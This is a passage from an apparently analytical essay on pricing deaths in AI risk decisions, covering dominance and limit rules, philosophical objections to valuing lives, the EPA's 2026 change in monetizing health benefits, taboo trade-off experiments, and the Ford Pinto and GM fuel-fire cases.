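User screening beats activity logs on both counts, so rejecting the logs doesn't require an exchange rate. This rule, which decision theorists call dominance, is the least controversial one available, but it applies to fewer choices as the list of harms grows. If two options were equally likely to come out ahead on each kind of harm, independently of the others, one would dominate half the time with two kinds of harm, but only once in 2,048 times with twelve.

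Another approach is to set a limit on each kind of harm. TU Delft describes Dutch work on flood defences that limits the risk to any individual, limits the risk of many deaths at once, and sets a third limit by weighing economic damage against the cost of the defences. The defences must meet the strictest of the three. In its example, nobody should face more than a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of drowning, and a flood kills a tenth of the people exposed, so the defences may fail at most once in 10,000 years. If a flood would kill 100 people, the limit on mass deaths is stricter and allows a failure only about once in 90,000 years.

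A regulator who limits only each person's risk could tolerate an AI risk that far exceeds a limit on mass deaths. HSE's limit for any member of the public is a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death. A 0.001% yearly chance of extinction from AI gives everyone on Earth a 1-in-100,000 risk, which is a tenth of that limit, but it exceeds the extended British line for mass deaths by a factor of 8 million.

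Meeting a limit also costs money, so a price per prevented death can be calculated afterwards. To get under HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, the developer in the main example would have to prevent an average of about 80 deaths a year. If that cost $8 billion a year, the limit would imply a value of $100 million per prevented death, whether or not anyone intended it. HSE accepts this at the top of its scale, where it rules out a risk whatever the benefits. Below the limit, it compares costs with benefits but weights the comparison towards safety. The withdrawn guidance valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentions a suggestion that operators close to the limit should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit, which would raise the effective price to as much as £16.5 million.

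One way to avoid putting a price on lives is to give them strict priority. The decision-maker compares expected deaths first and considers money only to break a tie. Expected deaths almost never tie exactly, so money would almost never affect the decision. Avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance of one death would take priority over avoiding a certain loss of $1 trillion. The rule can also lead to more deaths, because losing $1 trillion would kill people too. Griesmeyer and Okrent note that health tends to improve with living standards, and that making safety equipment carries its own risks.

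The obvious repair is to ignore small differences in deaths, but then the choices can go round in circles. Suppose a difference counts only if it exceeds one expected death, and consider three plans:

- Plan A causes no deaths and costs $3 billion.
- Plan B causes 0.9 expected deaths and costs $2 billion.
- Plan C causes 1.8 expected deaths and costs $1 billion.

Plan B beats plan A on cost, C beats B on cost, and A beats C on deaths, so whichever plan the decision-maker picks, the rule ranks another above it.

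Reporting results over a range of prices avoids both problems. Among the four safeguards, the hacking filter is best if a death is priced below about $4.4 million, user screening between $4.4 million and $8.3 million, and the biology filter above that. The hacking filter is therefore best at the British price, and the biology filter at the American price. Readers only have to agree on which of the three ranges the price falls in, and they don't need to agree even on that if every defensible price leads to the same choice.

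### AI proposals that keep harms in their own units

Several recent proposals for AI avoid a common unit, as Anterola and colleagues do when they count biological harm in casualties. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for deciding whether to authorise a particular AI system, goes furthest. It records possible consequences in twelve categories, including physical safety, privacy, dignity and autonomy, and harm to institutions. Each entry states who would suffer, how badly, for how long and whether the harm is reversible, along with either the level the organisation will tolerate or an outright prohibition. Nobody may trade a prohibition for business benefit, price non-monetary harms to add them to financial ones, or combine everything into a total score.

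When a harm can only be graded by level of severity, Srivastava suggests estimating the chance of reaching each level *or worse*. This produces an exceedance curve with named levels instead of amounts, so R-BED in effect replaces one curve with up to twelve. It also treats any irreversible harm as serious, however well the safeguards are supposed to work. Srivastava demonstrates the method on an invented refund-handling system and says nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions. R-BED's prohibitions and tolerances can stop a release, but they offer no way to choose between two releases that both pass when one is riskier for privacy and the other for physical safety.

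Other researchers try to set priorities from records of past harm. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) rank harms using only the order of severity levels, because they consider precise scores often arbitrary. They find that political and physical harms most need attention. But they report that their index closely tracks one that averages ranks, and averaging ranks treats every step between levels as equal. Moving an incident from the lowest level to the next then counts as much as moving one from the second-highest level to the highest. The index therefore still relies on an assumption about how much worse one harm is than another, even though it uses no monetary values.

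Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, apply a related method to 1,498 incidents from a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with separate severity ratings for ten kinds of harm. They use versions of the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to measure how concentrated the ratings are. The ratings are most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democratic harms. This doesn't mean that these harms are the worst, since the environmental ratings, for example, would be highly concentrated if nearly all the incidents did no environmental damage. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei say only that these categories may deserve a closer look. Past incidents also provide little evidence about events that kill 100,000 people, let alone extinction.

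### What each method can decide

The four safeguards show how differently the methods behave:

| Method | Choice among the four safeguards | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate curves | None | How to weigh deaths against money |
| Dominance | Rejects activity logs | The choice among the other three |
| Limits of 60 deaths and $400 million a year | User screening or activity logs | Which of the two, and whether to go further |
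| Strict priority for lives | Biology filter | Nothing, because money never counts |
| Score with $40 million per death | Biology filter | Whether $40 million is right |
| Range of prices | Hacking filter, user screening or biology filter | Which range the price falls in |

The limits rule out the biology filter because it leaves $550 million of economic harm, even though it is the best choice at the American price. Limits work better for deciding whether a developer may release a system than for dividing up a safety budget.

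A developer should publish an F-N curve beside its monetary curve, and list the scenarios behind both. Regulators can set limits on the chance of mass deaths directly from the F-N curve, provided they also define what counts as one system. To choose between safeguards that meet those limits, the developer should rule out dominated options and report which of the rest is best at each price per death.

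## Is it impossible or wrong to price a life?

Finding the best safeguard at each price per death assumes that a death can have a price. People who reject this assumption may mean any of three things. They may mean that deaths and money are *incommensurable*, so no common scale measures both. They could still think 100,000 deaths worse than losing $1 million, but not worse by any particular number of dollars. They may mean that deaths and money are *incomparable*, so in some choices between them, neither option is better, the two are not equally good, and no other relation between them can guide the choice. Or they may think that pricing deaths is wrong even if it is possible, just as auctioning votes would be wrong even though bidders could name their prices.

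Philosophers use "incommensurable" in different ways. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) starts from the basic meaning, the lack of a common measure, and finds that the term covers a jumble of ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses it only for pairs in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good.

### A safeguard or six million dollars

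Suppose a city council can either buy a safeguard that should prevent one death or return $6 million to its residents. The councillors can't call either option better. If that means the two are exactly equal, then $6 million is the price of a death. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that they are not equal:

1. The safeguard is neither better nor worse than $6 million.
2. $6,001,000 is better than $6 million.
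3. $6,001,000 is not better than the safeguard.
4. The safeguard and $6 million are therefore not equally good, because anything better than one of two equal options must also be better than the other.

If the premises are true, the safeguard is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to $6 million, and no exact price per death exists.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because there may be a true price that the councillors don't know. If two jars each hold about 6,000 coins, adding one coin to the first won't help anyone see which holds more, but there is still a fact about whether one holds more or they are equal. But it is hard to say what fact would make $6,482,113 the true price of preventing a death and $6,482,114 too high. Surveys might show what residents would pay for safety, but that may not be what preventing a death is worth.

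Another reply is that "better than" is vague. Just as a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, $6 million may be neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the safeguard. The philosopher John Broome defends this view, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes many counterexamples to his argument's central principle.

The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it makes the options incomparable. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, in which two things are "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, worked in such different fields that calling them equally creative seems wrong, but people can still compare their creativity. Chang holds that a small change of one kind can't make two comparable options incomparable. In the council's case,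 $1 is clearly worse than the safeguard, so the two are comparable. If raising the sum by a dollar never changes that, the safeguard and $6 million must be comparable too. But similar reasoning would show that a heap of sand is still a heap after someone has removed every grain, so her principle may fail somewhere along the chain, even if nobody can say where.

On any of these accounts, the safeguard is clearly better than $1,000, and $1 trillion is clearly better than the safeguard, if only because it could pay for many other safeguards. The small-improvement argument therefore shows at most that no exact price exists within some range, which may be wide.

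### Refusing to trade

Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that part of having some relationships is refusing to trade them for money. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, people who would weigh the offer have chosen a kind of life that may be good in other ways but leaves them incapable of real companionship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than the money, because it would imply that anyone who accepted was acting against reason.

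The argument seems to apply even more strongly to deaths. A parent who could name a price for a child's life would be a worse parent, however high the price. But a parent may buy a cheaper car that is slightly less safe, and few people would call that a betrayal. A spouse may also take a well-paid job abroad for a month. The VSL describes choices like these rather than the sale of a person.

Chang objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. This limits what Raz's argument can show about a loss curve. An AI developer has no marriage or friendship with the strangers it endangers, so it has no such relationship to protect by refusing to trade their lives for money. A society might still have a convention that its officials never name a price for a citizen. That would be a reason not to publish the price, but it wouldn't show that deaths and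 money can't be compared.

Elizabeth Anderson argued in her 1993 book *Value in Ethics and Economics* that people properly value different things in different ways. They use money, but love their friends and respect strangers. In later work she added that a comparison of overall value is neither true nor false if making it serves no practical purpose. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what they owe their mother and their friend, rather than try to measure both on one scale.

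Chang replies that people sometimes do need to make such comparisons. A regulator dividing a fixed budget has to make them. Asking what a developer owes the people it endangers is a good way to decide whether it may endanger them at all, but it helps much less in choosing between two safeguards that protect different numbers of strangers from different harms.

### When the victim has a name

Defenders of the VSL usually distinguish pricing small risks from pricing persons. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, argues that this defence fails. He treats cost-benefit analysis as a test of compensation. A project passes if the people who gain from it can pay the people who lose, so that nobody ends up worse off. No sum can compensate someone for immediate death, because money is no use to the dead, so a project certain to kill a known person has an infinite cost. Economists avoid this result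 by compensating everyone for a small risk before anyone knows who will die.

Broome thinks this takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. Suppose a computer has printed the victims' names and sealed them in a box. The project may pass the test if officials leave the box shut but fails if they open it, although the same people die either way. Or suppose one project will kill a known person and another will kill a thousand unknown people. At the American price, the thousand deaths cost $14.2 billion, while the single death has an infinite cost, so the project that kills a thousand does better on the test.

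In another of his cases, people ignore any risk below one in 10 million and ask for no compensation. A country of 50 million could then kill five people at random and record no cost. A fixed price per death avoids this. At $14.2 million per death, each person's risk counts as $1.42, and the total is $71 million. The deaths of a thousand unknown people also count as a thousand times as bad as the death of one known person. But an analyst who applies one price to known and unknown victims can no longer claim that the project leaves nobody worse off.

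"The VSL prices small risks, not persons" therefore accurately describes what researchers measure, but it doesn't justify anything to the people who die. *Is there a Statistical Value of a Life?* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2019) makes a similar point about industrial accidents, where the statistical life turns out afterward to have belonged to an identifiable person.

Broome thinks money can't measure life and death, but he doesn't conclude that life is infinitely valuable, or that every project that kills someone is wrong. He compares money to roses, which can measure even less. If people had to compensate one another in roses, no number would make up for a major loss, and many worthwhile projects would seem infinitely costly. He doesn't reject every way of valuing lives, and in *How to value a person's life* (2022) he hopes to help reconcile willingness to pay with the QALYs that health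 economists use.

A developer therefore can't defend a release by saying it has already counted the deaths at the official price, as if the victims had received the money. It can still use the price to decide how much to spend on preventing those deaths.

### Rights, consent and what gets left out

Kelman, a Harvard policy scholar, puts the objection in political terms in his 1981 article *Cost-Benefit Analysis*. He argues that some acts are wrong even when their benefits exceed their costs, and that governments don't use dollar totals to judge free speech or trial by jury. If workers have a right to a safe workplace, an employer can't override it merely by showing that the danger is profitable. Kelman doesn't regard such rights as absolute, and he says that when they conflict, officials must deliberate and should consider costs among other things.

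Kelman also fears that the act of pricing something lowers its value. Praise is worth less once someone has paid for it, and declaring a thing "not for sale" helps protect it. But most of his examples involve buying and selling, and an agency that uses a VSL sells nothing. Experiments on moral outrage are better evidence of how people react to an explicit price.

His criticism of the data is harder to dismiss. The extra pay for dangerous jobs partly reflects the choices of workers who have few alternatives or an unusual taste for risk. People may also want their government to value life more highly than they do in their own daily habits. Both are good reasons to doubt that a wage-based VSL is a neutral measurement, but they support using a higher price rather than none.

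The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling developed the critique further. In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), they warn that benefits nobody can price tend to be left out of the total, while the costs to industry are still counted. Ackerman (2004) took part in an environmental magazine's debate on the pair's charge that governments had in effect created a market in human lives without the consent of the people affected.

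The victims of AI misuse, unlike workers who accept a dangerous job for higher pay, haven't agreed to the risk. Pricing their deaths doesn't change that, so a low average loss can't by itself entitle a developer to endanger them. Leaving out the price doesn't solve the problem either, because people who die when a developer skips a cheap safeguard didn't agree to that. The lack of consent is therefore a much stronger objection to using a loss curve to justify a release than to using one to choose protections.

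### The price implied by a choice

Defenders of the VSL often reply that every safety budget or safety limit implies a price per death, so officials might as well be open about it.

Kelman answers that this misdescribes how the regulator reasoned. In a cost-benefit analysis, the price comes first and the arithmetic determines the decision. A regulator who deliberates may never think of a price, and may learn of one only when someone else divides the cost by the lives saved, so the number "did not play a causal role" in the decision.

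Dutch safety limits show that an implied price may reveal little about the reasons for a decision. According to Ale and colleagues, the Netherlands originally limited the yearly risk of death from industrial hazards to 1 in a million. It now allows 1 in 100,000 for floods and, in existing houses, 1 in 10,000 for earthquakes caused by gas extraction. The earthquake limit is about three times the risk of dying in traffic. The cost of protection was one reason both limits were loosened, although officially neither was based on a cost-benefit analysis. Anyone could calculate a price per death from each limit, but the difference would not show that the Dutch government values flood victims more than earthquake victims.

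An implied price can affect how many people die even if it played no part in officials' decisions. Suppose an agency funds one safeguard that prevents deaths at $50 million each and could expand another that prevents them at $2 million each. Moving $50 million from the first to the second would lead to one more death and prevent 25. The economist Kip Viscusi and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both defend the VSL partly by arguing that unequal implied prices lead to avoidable deaths in this way. *Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981) compared 57 lifesaving programmes and found striking differences in the cost per life saved.

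Such comparisons don't always show that moving money would help. The relevant figure is the cost of preventing the *next* death, and a programme with a low average cost may already have used up its cheapest options. Ale and colleagues suggest that roads may be easier to make safe than chemical plants. They also report Heinzerling's criticism that many estimates in one well-known table of costs were wrong, and that governments had already rejected measures that obviously cost too much. Money that one agency saves may also never reach another.

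A developer can move money between its own safeguards, so the argument applies well to its safety budget. But the argument doesn't require a price. If the budget is fixed and every safeguard prevents only deaths, the developer can fund those with the lowest cost per death prevented, whether it values preventing a death at $3 million or $14 million. It needs a price only to decide how large the budget should be, or to weigh deaths against other harms.

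Even then, the exact price may not matter. Graham and Vaupel found that, within a broad range, the value assigned to preventing a death usually didn't change the policy conclusion. It does change the conclusion for the $1 billion safeguard against the developer's mass-casualty scenario.

### What the EPA stopped counting

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, ozone and fine particles. It announced the change in *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a rule on emissions from turbines like those used in power plants.

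The agency's reasons concerned how benefits are estimated and counted, not whether lives and money are commensurable. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes them at length from EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026). The EPA held that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially where it published a single figure. It questioned counting benefits in places where the air already met national standards. It also objected that these two pollutants had supplied most of the benefits of many rules, including rules aimed at other pollutants. The agency said it would keep estimating emissions until it was "confident enough in the modeling to properly monetize those impacts". It therefore assumes that lives can be priced and that better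 models would let it do so.

If the problem is false precision, the natural fix is a wider range. Resources for the Future, a research institute whose economists have long worked on such valuations, notes that the EPA had published ranges and probability distributions for decades. It adds that the turbine analysis covers the uncertainty in industry's costs in six lines and still gives those costs in dollars. The EPA thus removed the dollar figures for benefits because of a fault that the cost figures share.

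The EPA's 2024 proposal for the turbines included an estimate of up to $670 million in long-term health benefits, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final rule had no such estimate, and $670 million would be too high for it because it reduces emissions by much less than the proposal would have. The agency limited its formal economic analysis to compliance costs and savings, according to the law firm Taft's *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*.

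When an analysis puts a monetary value on a rule's costs but not its benefits, weakening the rule nearly always looks like a gain. Resources for the Future found that repealing a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas production looked worthwhile if only industry's savings were counted, but would have been a net loss to the country once the rule's benefits were included. The institute's later paper, *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026), estimates that repealing greenhouse gas standards for power plants will forgo health benefits worth more than twice the savings the EPA claims. It also estimates that several finished and proposed rollbacks for power plants and cars would together cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050.

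None of this proves that the missing figure changed the turbine rule, since in many cases American law doesn't let the agency base its decision on such a comparison. The effect on what the public can see is more certain. Joe Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, says in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* that the change denies people key knowledge about the effects of reducing pollution.

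Kelman recommended that officials state the benefits in lives and the costs in dollars, then deliberate. The EPA's approach also differs from this, because no one can tell from a figure for tonnes of pollution how many people will die. A developer that refuses to price deaths should therefore publish how many deaths it expects.

### What would be left of the curve

If deaths and money are on a par within some range of prices, or "better than" is vague there, the developer can still draw its curve as a band. With the British and American prices as the limits, the loss from the mass-casualty event is between about $820 billion and $1.925 trillion. A safeguard that removed the scenario would be worth buying at every price of a life in that range if it cost $600 million a year, and at none if it cost $2.5 billion a year. At $1 billion a year, the developer could reasonably buy the safeguard or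 decline it.

That freedom can lose the developer money. Suppose it pays $1 billion for a safeguard that would prevent 100 deaths, which is $10 million per death. It later scraps the safeguard before it has prevented any and recovers $500 million, or $5 million per death. Both figures fall within the range, yet the developer has lost $500 million and saved nobody. Chang argues that people who choose between options on a par can commit to one, which gives them a reason to stick to it later. The developer should likewise pick a price within the range, publish it and use it for every decision. It would then have a single number again, but one it had committed to rather than a discovery about what a life is worth.

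If people can rank deaths against money but there is no common scale for the two, the developer can't put a dollar figure on any scenario that involves deaths. It can still give the chance of an outcome at least as bad as each scenario, as Srivastava suggests doing with levels of severity. But there is no average loss, because an average depends on *how much* worse one outcome is than another.

If deaths and money are incomparable, or adding them together is wrong, the developer must show deaths and monetary losses only on separate curves and leave the trade-off to people who can deliberate about it and are accountable for the result. The arguments above about rights and consent come closest to requiring this, but only when someone uses the total to justify exposing strangers to the risk. When someone is choosing how to protect those strangers, a published range of prices is easier to defend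 than an exact price or no price.

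## How do people and juries react when lives are weighed against money?

If a developer publishes a price per death, or even a range of prices, some readers will find the idea repugnant. Psychologists have measured this reaction in experiments, and American car makers have faced it in court.

### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Most people can say what they would pay for a sofa, but they find the question of what their children are worth in money offensive as well as difficult. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, explain this with a theory of four kinds of relationship, based on sharing according to need (as in families), authority (as in armies), equality (as in elections) and market pricing. A trade-off becomes taboo when someone applies market pricing to one of the other three, for example by offering to buy a vote.

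The theory calls a value *sacred* if a community treats it as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is improper. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary things, such as money and house cleaning. A taboo trade-off is between something sacred and something ordinary, such as a life and money. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred things, such as one life and another.

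In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues tested the theory on students from campus political groups. The students judged five routine purchases and nine taboo ones, including organs, votes and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians hardly objected to either, while socialists disliked even some of the routine purchases.

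The researchers also asked the students to help campaign against a fictitious plan to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives who had just read the list of taboo purchases were about a point more willing to help than those who had not. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, in which people try to reaffirm their values after merely thinking about a taboo exchange.

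### The hospital administrator

In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator who must decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In the taboo versions, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic versions, there is only one liver, and a six-year-old boy needs it too. Robert either finds the decision easy and makes it quickly, or finds it very difficult and makes it after long thought. He then either saves Johnny or doesn't, which gives eight versions.

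Participants rated the decision on scales such as moral to immoral. They also said whether Robert should lose his job, whether they would end a friendship with him over the decision, and whether they would volunteer for an organ-donation campaign.

In the taboo version, outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. In the tragic version, it was about 3.8 whichever boy he saved. The effect of deliberation also depended on the type of trade-off:

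| Average outrage (1 to 7) | Quick, easy decision | Slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life against $1 million | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life against another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants judged Robert more favorably if he thought for a long time when choosing between two children, but less favorably if he did so when choosing between a child and money. This was true even when he made the choice participants wanted. Outrage was 1.51 when he saved Johnny quickly and about 3.4 when he did so after long thought. Participants were also more willing to volunteer after reading about a slow decision between a child and money (5.33) than a quick one (4.46).

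Tetlock and colleagues take this as evidence that considering a taboo trade-off is itself an offence. But participants may simply have been judging Robert's character. If he agonises over whether to spend $1 million on Johnny, he probably doesn't value the boy's life at much more than that. The experiment also can't separate slowness from difficulty, because it always varied them together.

The participants' view that the child should be saved agrees with official prices, since $1 million is below both the American and the British price per death. They would disagree with a cost-benefit analyst only about whether Robert should have had to think about the decision.

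### Changing the comparison

The taboo version leaves out the patients whom better equipment and doctors might save. If readers had been told that the $1 million would save five other children, the choice would have been tragic, and the theory predicts that they would have judged Robert more favourably for thinking about it at length.

Other research finds that people's judgements depend on which options they can compare. Bartels (2008) found that when participants judged a decision that harms some people by itself, their approval depended on their moral rules and style of thinking, but when they judged it alongside the alternative, their approval depended on the total harm.

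Offering people more money to give up a sacred value is less likely to help. Scientific American reports that people offered cash to do so react with anger and disgust, and become less flexible in negotiations.

A developer could therefore reduce outrage by comparing a safeguard it rejected with the one it bought instead, and stating how many deaths each would prevent. This comparison is honest only if the money went to the other safeguard, because if it went to shareholders, the developer was still trading lives against money.

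### Ford's memo and the Pinto

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured. According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The punitive award was later reduced to $3.5 million.

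The case is remembered for a Ford memo that priced deaths at $200,000 each. Mother Jones' *$11 vs. Burn Death* (1977) printed its calculation:

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 180 deaths × $200,000, plus 180 serious burns × $67,000, plus 2,100 vehicles × $700 | $49.5 million |
| Costs | 12.5 million vehicles × $11 | $137.5 million |

Ford wrote the memo containing these figures in 1973, after Grimshaw's crash, to argue against a proposed federal safety rule. The memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not in rear-end collisions, and it covered all manufacturers' vehicles sold in the United States. Yet in the popular version of the story, Ford used the figures to decide that letting Pinto drivers burn was cheaper than fixing the car. A course handout from AGSM, an Australian business school, still says that Ford left the Pinto unmodified because of this analysis.

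The $200,000 came from the regulator's estimate of what a road death cost society. Most of that was lost earnings, and the handout shows only $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. The memo uses this societal cost and doesn't estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits, so it resembles a societal curve more than a company curve.

Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, says the plaintiffs used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous. If so, the memo was poor evidence of why Ford had built the car as it did. The jury also had the design of the fuel tank and filler pipe to consider, so the $125 million award can't be read as a verdict on pricing lives. According to the Cato Institute, a jury acquitted Ford when Indiana later prosecuted the company for homicide over another Pinto fire.

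The memo's value per death was still much too low. With the memo's other figures unchanged, the safety rule would have been worth its cost at about $690,000 per death. Viscusi uses a VSL of $7 million in 2000 dollars, or roughly $1.8 million in 1973 dollars. At that value, preventing the deaths alone would have been worth $324 million, more than twice the cost of the rule.

Another Ford document fits the popular story better. It recommended delaying fuel-system improvements until 1976 to save $20.9 million. After a fire in a Ford Mustang II killed Terri Stubblefield, a Georgia jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages. The court cited Ford's decision to put off safety devices to protect its profits.

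### General Motors and the Ivey memo

In June 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors (GM), wrote a memo on deaths in fuel fires, reproduced in Jalopnik's *The Ivey Memo*. He assumed at most 500 deaths a year in GM's 41 million cars on the road and used a government study's value of $200,000 per death, which came to about $2.40 per car. For new cars, he assumed 55 deaths a year among 5 million vehicles, so preventing every fire would be worth $2.20 per car. He made no recommendation, and added that it was "really impossible to put a value on human life".

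Lawyers for burn victims later said that a safer fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi blames the memo's low price per death, and calculates that a VSL of $7 million would raise the benefit per car from $2.20 to $77. His calculation overstates the correction because it uses year-2000 dollars, but even a quarter of $77 is more than $8.59.

The memo has another large error that doesn't depend on the price of a death. The $2.20 covers only one year of a car's life. With 41 million cars on the road and 5 million new ones a year, a car lasted about eight years. Preventing every fire death over that time would be worth roughly $20 per car, even at $200,000 per death and before discounting. The $8.59 tank would have been worth buying if it prevented just under half of those deaths.

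Ivey also wrote that the deaths were "costing General Motors" $2.40 per car, although the government's figure of $200,000 per death measured the cost to society. GM would not have paid that much for every death. Describing the loss to society as a cost to GM made the company look as if it were weighing safety only against its own costs.

GM spent years keeping the memo away from juries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer's Memo Returns to Haunt GM*. In 1981 Ivey told the company's lawyers that he had written it for managers at GM's Oldsmobile division. He later testified at least 20 times that he couldn't remember why he had written it, and GM persuaded judges that it was only a private exercise. Juries began to see the memo in 1998, after a Florida judge forced GM to hand over the lawyers' notes.

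The largest verdict came in Los Angeles in 1999. A drunk driver had hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu on Christmas Eve 1993, and the fire burned Patricia Anderson, her four children and a friend. The jury awarded them $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The Seattle Times' *$4.9 Billion Awarded In Exploding Gas Tank Case* (1999) reports that the memo apparently influenced the jurors strongly, but also that the court didn't let GM tell them the other driver was drunk. The judge cut the punitive damages to $1.09 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Files Appeal of $1.2-Billion Verdict, Calling Trial Unfair*. Reuters' *GM settles $1.2 billion lawsuit over car fire* reports that GM appealed, then settled on undisclosed terms.

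One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." But the jurors had also seen the lawyers' notes, which the plaintiffs used to portray GM as deceitful. The verdict doesn't show how much of the $4.8 billion was for pricing lives and how much was for hiding that GM had done so. GM had also lost a large verdict before the memo came out, when a Georgia jury awarded $105 million in 1993 over the death of Shannon Moseley, a 17-year-old who died in a burning GM truck. An appeals court later overturned that verdict. Viscusi says a witness in that trial described GM's analysis of fuel fires, but according to the Los Angeles Times, plaintiffs had to do without the Ivey memo itself until 1998.

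### Viscusi's mock jurors

An experiment can isolate the effect of an analysis from everything else in a trial. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a car-accident case. In the main versions, a company chose not to spend $40 million, or $400 per car, on an electrical design change that would have prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages. A second experiment with 206 people tested two more versions.

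| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per death, the amount courts had awarded | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per death, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company never used (second experiment) | 89% | $3 million |
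| Analysis, with an explanation of the other safety improvements such studies had led to (second experiment) | 76% | $1 million |

An analysis thus raised the typical award, and a higher value of life raised it further. Viscusi suggests that participants treated the company's price as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message. MacCoun replied in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the result should surprise nobody after the Pinto controversy. Some participants may have recognised the story.

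Viscusi concludes that people punish companies even for sound analyses, but the company in the experiment probably made the wrong decision. The design change cost $4 million per death prevented, and in *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life* (2000), Viscusi reports that most VSL estimates fell between $3 million and $9 million. At the middle of that range, the company should have paid for the change. Participants who wanted to punish it could have been right, although this doesn't explain why they punished it most when the value it placed on a life was closest to the evidence.

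The awards are also less extreme than they look. If every death led to $800,000 in compensation and $3.5 million in punitive damages, each would cost the company $4.3 million, so spending $4 million to prevent one would save it a little money. The $10 million award is far larger than it needs to be to create that incentive.

The participants read short descriptions and didn't hear from witnesses or the company's lawyers. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert had criticised an earlier study by Viscusi and a colleague as a weak basis for changing the law. Judges may also correct some jury errors. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors than mock jurors in assessing damages. The experiments are decent evidence that a written price can increase an award, but they don't show how large the increase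 would be in a real trial.

### Why a company might avoid drawing the curve

In court, a curve that prices deaths could be evidence that a developer took the danger seriously, or that it knew people might die and decided saving them wasn't worth the money. A company that fears the second interpretation may prefer to have nothing in writing.

Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits discouraged GM from analysing the economics of its faulty ignition switches, which had caused at least 13 deaths by the time the company recalled millions of cars in 2014. GM's 315-page investigation mentions no economic analysis of the switch, and the company had told staff to avoid words such as "defect". At the $9.1 million value of a statistical life then in use, 13 deaths come to $118 million, more than the recall's estimated cost of $100 million. Even a crude analysis could have favoured an earlier recall, though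 nobody knew the number of deaths in advance. Viscusi admits that nobody has established that fear of lawsuits was the reason for the lack of analysis, and ordinary carelessness could also explain it.

Avoiding analysis gives a company limited protection from punishment. In Viscusi's first experiment, 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. Estimating deaths without putting a monetary value on them may not help much either. After the Moseley trial, jurors kept saying of GM that "they knew", and an F-N curve with a 0.1% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths would show that an AI developer also knew of the danger.

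The developer's best defence is a record of what it did because of the curve, including which safeguards it bought, which it rejected and where the money went. The mock jurors were most lenient when the company explained that its analyses had led to other safety improvements. A company curve that values the thirty hospital deaths only at the compensation the developer expects to pay would be the hardest to defend, because it looks like the calculation people believe Ford made.

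### Whether the outrage is justified

Outrage is good evidence that people expect those who control dangers to treat a stranger's life as more than an expense. A company that ignores this expectation will lose their trust. A government also has reason to care whether citizens can accept how it makes decisions about their safety.

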